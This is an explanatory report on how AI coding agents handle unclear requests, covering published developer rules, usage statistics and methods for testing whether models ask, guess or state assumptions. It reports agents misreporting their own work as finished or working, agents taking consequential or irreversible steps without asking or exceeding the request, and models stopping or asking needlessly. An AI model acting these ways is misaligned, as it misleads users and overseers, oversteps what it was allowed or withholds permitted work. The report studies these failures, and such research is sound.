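These results suggest that an organised record of decisions can help people understand their code. But Aporia's users had made many of the decisions themselves, and answering its questions may have helped more than reading the list. A list extracted from finished code wouldn't require the same thought. Even with Aporia, one participant admitted just clicking yes on some questions, and most said they didn't always look at the tests it generated for each decision.

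People may also see no reason to check a list when the result looks right. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of people building websites with coding agents, some participants felt no desire to review the changes because they could preview the site. A preview would show a button in the wrong colour but not how the site stores passwords.

*Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that displays structural changes made by coding agents. Its 12 test users consulted it mainly after large changes or failed bug fixes, when they needed to decide whether the code still matched what they wanted. A list of assumptions would probably be most useful at the same times.

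## Developers' rules and the behaviour of assistants in use

A separate tool can list a model's assumptions, but a developer can also train the model to state them in its reply or to ask about them first. OpenAI has published rules on this since 2024.

### From asking to stating assumptions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was the first draft of a document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the section "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", OpenAI wrote that an assistant in a live conversation should ask instead of guessing when a request is "markedly unclear".

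The rule was different when a program would receive the reply instead of a person. A developer could mark such messages `interactive=false`, and the assistant then had to proceed despite some ambiguity and return only what the message asked for. The draft effectively required the assistant to make assumptions without stating them. For the chart of sales by region, it would return a line of pandas code without explaining that the bars show revenue. OpenAI had a practical reason, since a sentence of English pasted into a code file would stop the program from running. A comment in the code would be harmless, but the ban on extra content seems to exclude comments too unless the developer requests them.

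By 2025 the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This is an improvement for small coding tasks, where a stated assumption is easy to correct.

The rule is only a guideline, the lowest of OpenAI's levels of authority. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec, context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. By the same logic, a user who writes "just give me the code" has presumably permitted the model to leave its assumptions unstated.

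Both that version and OpenAI's February 2025 version use the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI advises the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

The October version also covers short follow-up messages. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies. Suppose someone asks about sales in 2026 and then types "plot revenue by region". West leads the chart if the model keeps the year, but North leads if it doesn't. Keeping the year is the better guess, but the user may not realise the model had to choose.

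OpenAI's rules for agents, added in September 2025, focus more on the consequences of a guess. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an agent may act only within a scope, including costs, that the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. In March 2026, OpenAI said agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects.

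These rules are especially useful when nobody is available to answer. The October version no longer lists `interactive` among the message settings, and it says that a model inside another company's software can't determine whether there is a separate end user. A question that nobody answers could stop the work indefinitely, so it is usually safer to do the reversible part and report the assumptions.

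OpenAI revised the Spec again on August 18, 2026. Its summary of the changes mentions false premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but no change to the rule on clarifying questions.

Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and it encourages other developers to do the same. Such statements describe a company's aims. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its released models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

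### Advice for a model that asks too much

A model can also follow the rule too often. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely than earlier models to ask a question where they would have made an assumption. It can therefore stop when the user expects it to carry on.

Most of the guide's sample instructions on this point encourage the model to act. One tells it to infer what the user wants and keep going unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. Another tells it to treat "can you..." as a request to do the work. A third tells it to finish everything it already has permission to do before asking, so that the user can judge a concrete result.

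Asking late works for a chart, which is quick to correct, but not for a job like the day-long training run in the earlier comparison. The sample instructions make exceptions for damage that is hard to undo, but a wasted day of computing destroys nothing, so a model following them could reasonably start the run without asking.

The instruction to ask late also tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers about hypothetical risks. OpenAI is probably trying to prevent tiresome safety notes, but a model might also leave out a note such as "I used revenue, not units". A developer who copies this text should probably add that the model must still report its assumptions.

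GPT-6 Astra also tends to keep working while it asks questions, and users can send it corrections in the meantime. This avoids much of the conflict between asking and proceeding.

Eric Provencher, who writes as someone working on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives similar advice in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, a post on X. Users of earlier models often wrote strict instructions to ask before acting, because those models had acted without permission. Provencher says GPT-6 Astra follows such instructions strictly and may stop where the user would be happy for it to continue.

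The post recommends saying in advance what counts as finished and giving standing permission for work known to be safe. Its example allows the agent to run local tests, fix failures caused by its own change and rerun the tests without asking each time. The example justifies this by stating that the tests use disposable data and have no access to the live system. Provencher also warns that guidance that helps OpenAI's smaller models may restrict Astra too much. That fits the experiments on shortened bug reports, where the same encouragement made some models ask more and one ask less.

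The complaint that the model stops unnecessarily is believable, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own flagship model, but neither the guide nor the post says how often this happens.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic has published figures comparing Claude's questions with users' interruptions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, grouped by task complexity. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations to check it.

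Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but their rate rose more slowly than Claude's. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted, according to a copy of Anthropic's summary posted in a CFA UK forum.

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. But harder tasks also leave more details unspecified. If a complex task has five times as many gaps as a simple one and Claude asks twice as many questions, it asks about a smaller share of the gaps.

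Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
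| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests account for only 13% of Claude's stops. However, Claude also stops to offer a choice of approaches when the user hasn't picked one, so up to 48% of the stops may concern something the request left open. Users made 32% of their interruptions to add context or corrections, and in some of these cases they had probably caught a wrong assumption.

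These percentages don't show how often Claude asks when a request is vague. If users sent 1,000 vague requests and Claude asked about 100 and guessed on the other 900, only the 100 questions would count towards the 13%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also cautions that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the results.

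Most wrong guesses in Claude Code probably waste little time, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. A wrong guess can waste more time in the longest turns, which have become longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

People also change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to rely less on checking every step and more on noticing when something goes wrong.

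### What developers objected to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone does notice. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. The agents included Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which work inside a code editor, and Claude Code, which people in this sample ran from the command line.

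GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes of misalignment, meaning cases where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It then checked each episode against quotations from the log and discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled the causes, and could give an episode more than one.

| Cause | All | Editor | Command line |
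|---|---|---|---|
| Agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| Log doesn't reveal the cause | 26.9% | 29.0% | 22.9% |
| Request was underspecified, ambiguous or inconsistent | 15.4% | 17.7% | 11.2% |
| Agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Agent did more than the developer requested | 9.5% | 10.7% | 7.3% |
| Agent lost track of earlier context | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
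| Agent's defaults overrode an explicit instruction | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

In about 15% of the episodes, a request left something important open. In one, the developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to move between, but the agent built a list that keeps loading as the user scrolls. Both readings are reasonable, and the agent could have prevented the problem by asking or by stating its choice. The label attributes the problem to the developer's message, although one could equally blame the agent for not asking.

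Only 2.4% of the episodes involved an agent replacing a clear instruction with its own default. For example, some developers asked for a minimal script, and the agent added checks for data that was already validated. The 2.4% figure may be too low, because an episode in which an agent ignored an instruction out of habit would fall into the leftover category, "didn't follow a clear instruction", unless the log showed the habit.

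The cause labels are among the least reliable in the study. The two experts chose the same labels for 65% of a sample, and GPT-5.4 matched their final decisions in 72%. Many episodes also have no known cause. If unclear requests caused all of these, they would account for about 42% of episodes instead of 15%. That is unlikely, because unknown causes are most common in cases of faulty code and false progress reports. The safest reading is that unclear requests cause a substantial minority of the visible problems, and that agents ignore clear instructions considerably more often.

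Better requests would therefore prevent only some of these problems. A developer can explicitly ask for a minimal script and still get extra checks. Requests were more often the cause in the editor than on the command line, but the two groups used different agents for different work, so the setting may not explain the difference.

In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. This weakens the case for relying on stated assumptions. A note that "the chart covers all dates" helps only if the code includes them all.

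Tang and colleagues also found that in 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the developer had to object in 91.5%, while agents corrected themselves in 3%. The resolution figures are partly a result of the method. The study included an episode only if a developer objected, so it would usually miss mistakes that an agent caught before the developer did.

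### Complaints in both directions

Public complaints give some idea of whether people object more to agents that guess or to agents that ask. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. Using a language model, they found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of these posts.

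In 276 of the failures (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. One GitHub Copilot user complained that a human colleague would have paused. In 81 failures (1.2%), the agent asked for permission or information when it should have continued. Complaints about too few questions were more than three times as common as complaints about too many.

The difference doesn't mean that agents should simply ask more. The two categories aren't exact opposites, because the larger one covers only risky steps. It wouldn't include an agent that silently plots revenue instead of units. In another 301 failures (4.5%), agents stopped before finishing, which resembles the behaviour OpenAI describes in GPT-6 Astra. The posts also predate that model, so they can't show whether its extra questions annoy people.

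Reddit posts are also a poor guide to how often failures happen. The team showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked whether they had encountered each kind of failure. The ranking from their answers barely correlated with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People presumably post about failures that were dramatic or wasted a lot of time or money, and rarely about a needless question that took half a minute to answer.

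### Mistakes that leave no complaint

All of this evidence depends on someone noticing a problem or on the agent stopping to ask. If a user wants a chart of units sold but gets one of revenue, titled "Sales by region", and puts it in a report without noticing, the log looks the same as a success. The user has no reason to object, interrupt Claude or write a post.

Some developers notice an agent's wrong assumption but don't mention it in the conversation. Tang's team excluded cases where a developer rejected the code or repaired it by hand without comment, because chat logs don't record them. They cite an earlier study of 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of the code written by agents remained in the final version. Developers remove code for many reasons, including a change of plan, but some of the other 56% probably contained wrong assumptions that nobody mentioned to the agent.

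Surveys have a similar gap. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of Mittal's 73 participants could describe a specific failure. Of the 16 people who later read about an agent praising or apologising excessively, 13 found it familiar, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Participants also rated the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints overrepresent the least harmful failures.

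This also makes trends hard to interpret. The rate of misalignment per message in Tang's logs fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have become better at working out what people want. But people may also have started delegating larger tasks and reading less of the code, in which case some wrong assumptions would no longer appear in the logs even if agents still made them as often.

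## How to test and report a model's assumptions

A tester decides in advance what the request means and compares every result with that meaning. A test can therefore reveal wrong assumptions that logs of real use can't, because nobody noticed them at the time.

### Four versions of one request

A test based on the sales table could start with a complete request and three altered versions of it.

| | Spelled correctly | Misspelled |
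|---|---|---|
| Complete | Plot total revenue by region for 2026 as vertical bars, highest first | Plto total revneue by regoin for 2026 as vertcal bars, highest first |
| Incomplete | Plot sales by region | Plto slaes by regoin |

Comparing rows shows the effect of missing details, and comparing columns shows the effect of typos. The version with both problems tests whether typos also make a model less likely to mention a missing detail, which separate tests would miss. As in most typo experiments, the numbers in the requests stay the same.

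Someone other than the author of the complete request should check that it is complete. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimated that between 16% and just over half of the questions in four question-answering benchmarks are underspecified. For example, the question in the title doesn't specify the championship, the date, or what counts as rich. The estimate is rough because the model that sorted the questions was right only 77% of the time on an expert-checked set.

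The omissions should also resemble real ones. Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of questions that three junior researchers asked a research agent. Of the 176 last versions that added something, 45% added a limit such as a period or place, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. The team then had a model remove the same kinds of detail from complete questions. GPT-4o distinguished the results from the researchers' own first versions with only 54–58% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Three people are a small sample, but copying their omissions is more realistic than deleting words at random.

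The tester then lists the acceptable readings before seeing any output. For "plot sales by region", the list might include total revenue and total units, for all dates or only 2026, in any ordinary type of chart. The intended reading, total revenue in 2026, is one of these. If the tester wrote the list after seeing the output, a neat chart of average revenue might seem acceptable too.

Wen and colleagues score both answers against the complete question, much as Ambig-DS kept the original scoring program for both copies of each task:

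effect of the omission = average of [S(answer to incomplete request) − S(answer to complete request)]

Here S measures how well an answer satisfies the complete request. Suppose a model draws the intended chart in 90% of attempts with the complete request and 30% with the incomplete one. The effect is −60 percentage points. But if 85% of the charts from the incomplete request are on the list of acceptable readings, most of that loss comes from reasonable guesses that were wrong for this user. As with sets of valid charts, the tester needs both scores to distinguish these guesses from charts that fit no acceptable reading.

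### Scoring the reply as well as the result

The tester should run each version many times, in a new conversation each time. If a model plots units in 30% of its replies, ten replies will usually include one to five charts of units, and 100 replies will usually include 21 to 39. Repeating one request shows only how the model handles that request, so the tester needs many different requests to support a claim about chart requests in general.

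Running the code shows which chart the user gets, but someone also has to read the replies to find out what the model told the user. Five measures cover the charts and the replies.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Intended reading reached | Share of results that match the intended reading, with a separate figure for any acceptable reading |
| Assumption stated | Share of replies that correctly name the model's choice, out of those where it made one |
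| Question asked when needed | Share of incomplete requests that led to a question about a missing detail |
| Question asked when not needed | Share of complete requests that led to a question |
| Effort to correct | Messages, words or minutes between the first reply and the intended result |

Graders need a written rule for what counts as a question. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues count any explicit request to the user for information, approval or permission that the task requires, even if the agent carries on without waiting. They don't count doubts in private notes, rhetorical questions, offers of unrelated extra work, or stopping without asking.

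A genuine question may still be about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, sorted 609 questions by subject. Only 24% were about requirements the user had left out, while 53% were about requirements the user had already stated. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. In one failure, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024.

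Some scoring methods assume that an answer to an agent's question solves the problem, but it may not. When an agent asks a question, AM-Bench can replace the result of that run with the agent's average over three runs with complete instructions. This avoids having to simulate a user, but it is generous to the agent. In Ambig-SWE, models that got answers still did worse than they did with full information.

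Effort is the hardest of the five to simulate. A scripted user can object as soon as a chart is wrong, but a real user may not notice that the bars show units. The tester can measure the effort for users who notice, and separately count the wrong results that came with no hint of the assumption.

### Two models that ask equally often

Suppose a tester gives two models 100 complete and 100 incomplete requests, and each model asks a question in 50 of the 200 cases.

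| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on incomplete requests | 45 | 20 |
| Questions on complete requests | 5 | 30 |
| Precision: share of questions that were needed | 90% | 40% |
| Recall: share of incomplete requests that led to a question | 45% | 20% |
| Accuracy: share of correct decisions to ask or not | 70% | 45% |

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) defines these last three measures. A model that never asked a question would have an accuracy of 50%, so Model B's choices are worse than never asking. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to judge when a question is worthwhile, reports that real methods with similar asking rates can also differ substantially in accuracy.

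As with the permissive and conservative instructions in Ambig-DS, the results depend heavily on how common incomplete requests are. If only 100 of 1,000 everyday requests were incomplete, Model A's precision would fall from 90% to 50% and Model B's from 40% to about 7%. A report should therefore give separate asking rates for complete and incomplete requests.

Model B could still be the better choice for quick charts. Suppose it states its assumption in 72 of the 80 incomplete cases where it doesn't ask for clarification, while Model A does so in 11 of its 55. Then eight of Model B's users would get code based on an unstated assumption, compared with 44 of Model A's.

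These counts are the same whether a model asks one good question or a list of 20. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores individual questions instead. Precision is the share of questions that are relevant, recall is the share of gaps that the questions address, and an F1 score combines the two. An agent that asked fifty questions per task to be safe would have precision near zero.

### Defaults that change with an update

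Test results can go out of date because a model's defaults change. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues compared how models handled the same requirement when it was stated and when it was left out, using prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement almost every time, but leaving a requirement out still lowered the rate at which they met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

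When a developer updated a model, compliance with 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write replies that were easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

The paper's summary says that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changes. That is roughly right for model changes, but the evidence on prompt changes is slightly different. Results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another, but that variation includes improvements.

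The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may have steadier defaults. Retesting after an update is still sensible, because developers are unlikely to announce changes to these defaults.

Stating every requirement can also make a model miss more of them. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% of requirements when a prompt contained 19. If a tester's complete request is very long, the model may do badly on it, which would make omissions look less harmful than they are.

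### Early guesses that persist

Many users add details after the first reply, when the model may already have written code based on a wrong guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. One conversation starts with "Let's find large stores". The user later explains that a large store has more products than average, but the model might already have written a database query about floor area.

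Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Rewording the instruction into pieces was not the main cause, because models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. These figures may understate the losses. Laban and colleagues explain in the version of their paper published in 2026 that a model could try again after each message and that each conversation was scored by its best answer.

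The team ran each instruction ten times. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On a pass-or-fail task, an instruction that a model solves in five of ten runs has an unreliability of 100, and one that it always solves has an unreliability of 0. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by about 15% but more than doubled unreliability, to around 50 points. With randomness at its minimum, GPT-4o's unreliability in these conversations was still about 30 points, so testers still need repeated samples at that setting.

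Laban's team attributes much of the loss to models answering too early and then building on their own wrong answers. In another experiment, on four of the tasks, the simulated user repeated every detail in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it scored when the first message contained the complete instruction.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation more directly on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers replaced all of the model's earlier replies in finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had it write the last reply again. Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. Removing the replies also removes useful work, so the harm from wrong guesses could be larger than this.

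The same team then selected conversations that had gone badly even though the model could do the task when given a complete instruction. In 48.4% of the pass-or-fail cases, replacing a single earlier reply led to a correct answer. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the new answers would have been right by chance. Early guesses affect later answers but probably explain only part of the loss.

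Later tests have also found this loss. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found a drop of 33% in newer models, but only 10–20% for some models on Python tasks. *SCB* (2026) found losses of 5 to 25 points in four commercial speech systems. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) found drops of at least 31% in five small open models. They then trained the models to wait or ask when details were missing, and to answer as they would a single complete message. This restored 92–100% of the single-message performance on maths problems, which suggests that the problem is largely a learned behaviour that training can change.

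Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that an early guess is often a sensible way to help, and that the simulated user never corrects a wrong one. A real person who saw a query about floor area would probably point out the mistake. Laban, however, suspects that losses are larger in real conversations, because people also change their minds. Both views are plausible, and a simulation with such a passive user can't show which is right. A tester can at least include a correction by replying "I meant units" and checking that the new chart shows units and is otherwise unchanged.

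### Who decides what the user wanted

So far, the tester has decided which readings are acceptable by listing them. Two proposals from 2026 would instead let other people decide or base the decision on the project.

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, published in July by Schneier and Raghavan, proposes measuring the gap between what a user asks for and what an agent does. Human judges would decide whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. An agent could fail by reading the words too literally, such as by buying a coffee plantation when someone asks for coffee. It could also reach the right goal by unacceptable means, such as hacking an airline to book a seat. A benchmark would offer the agent tempting shortcuts, score its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause.

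The proposal has no formula or results yet. Reasonable people disagree, so each case would need several judges and a rule for split votes. The coefficient would also miss most of the assumptions in a chart of sales. Revenue is a reasonable reading of "sales", so plotting it wouldn't count as a failure even if the user wanted units. Schneier and Raghavan warn that a model could get a perfect score by refusing to act or by asking endless questions, so they would not use the measure alone.

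In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the answer in the project. In their main example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking them wouldn't reveal it, but an agent can work it out from the records.

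The team calls this ability outcome alignment and tests it on 64 software and research tasks. Each has five requirements that a program can check, and the team fixed them before any agent started. If rᵢ is 1 when requirement i holds and 0 when it doesn't, then:

success = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅

A task counts as failed if the model misses even one requirement. A separate score gives the share of requirements met. The incomplete instructions cover at most two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks they cover none.

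The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received the incomplete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9%, although it still met 48.8% of the individual requirements, down from 88.8%. After each failed attempt, the simulated owner described a problem, such as a double charge. With up to four attempts, Sol succeeded on 29.7% of the tasks. Agents often fixed the reported problem without correcting the underlying rule.

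The benchmark's makers decide what each project needs. Claude Opus 5 was the main model used to draft the tasks, and human reviewers checked that the evidence in each project points to one required behaviour. This makes the grading consistent but leaves out preferences that only the user knows, such as the order of the bars. The team also examined 100 real coding sessions and judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. It would presumably have had to ask about or guess the other 48%.

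The two measures could give different results for the same work. An agent that rebuilt the whole payment system to prevent double charges might meet all five requirements, but human judges might think it had gone far beyond a request for a retry. Unrequested changes lower the outcome score only if they break a requirement, and the score doesn't depend on whether the agent tells the owner about them.

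### What a report should contain

Readers need a record of the test to repeat it or dispute its conclusions. This table gives invented entries for the sales chart.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact request | "Plto slaes by regoin", errors included, with the data file |
| Model and date | Full version name, settings for reasoning and randomness, 1 December 2026 |
| System instructions | Complete text, or the name of the product if the text is hidden |
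| Whether the model could ask | Yes, and a scripted user answered from a fixed list |
| Number of samples | 100 for each of the four versions, each in a new conversation |
| Replies | All 400 in full, including the text around the code |
| Accepted readings | Total revenue or units, all dates or 2026, with proof that the list came first |
| Grading method | A program checks the plotted values, and two people label the replies and report how often they agree |

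Several of these items can each change the result. Agents in AM-Bench asked questions more often with some connecting software than with others. The grading method includes the choice of which code block to grade, and that choice made Haiku appear to improve with typos on BigCodeBench. Readers can use the full replies to check for such problems or to apply a stricter rule about what counts as a stated assumption.

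Replies shared online usually come with almost none of this. Suppose a screenshot shows a model answering "plto slaes by regoin" with a chart about Pluto. If genuine, it proves that the mistake can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because people share surprising replies and ignore ordinary ones. If 100,000 people sent similar requests and the model failed once in 10,000, about ten people would still have such a screenshot to share.

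Getting a normal chart when repeating the request doesn't rule out occasional failures. If the model failed 1% of the time, there would still be about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 attempts would all succeed. A tester would need about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate for that request was below 1%.
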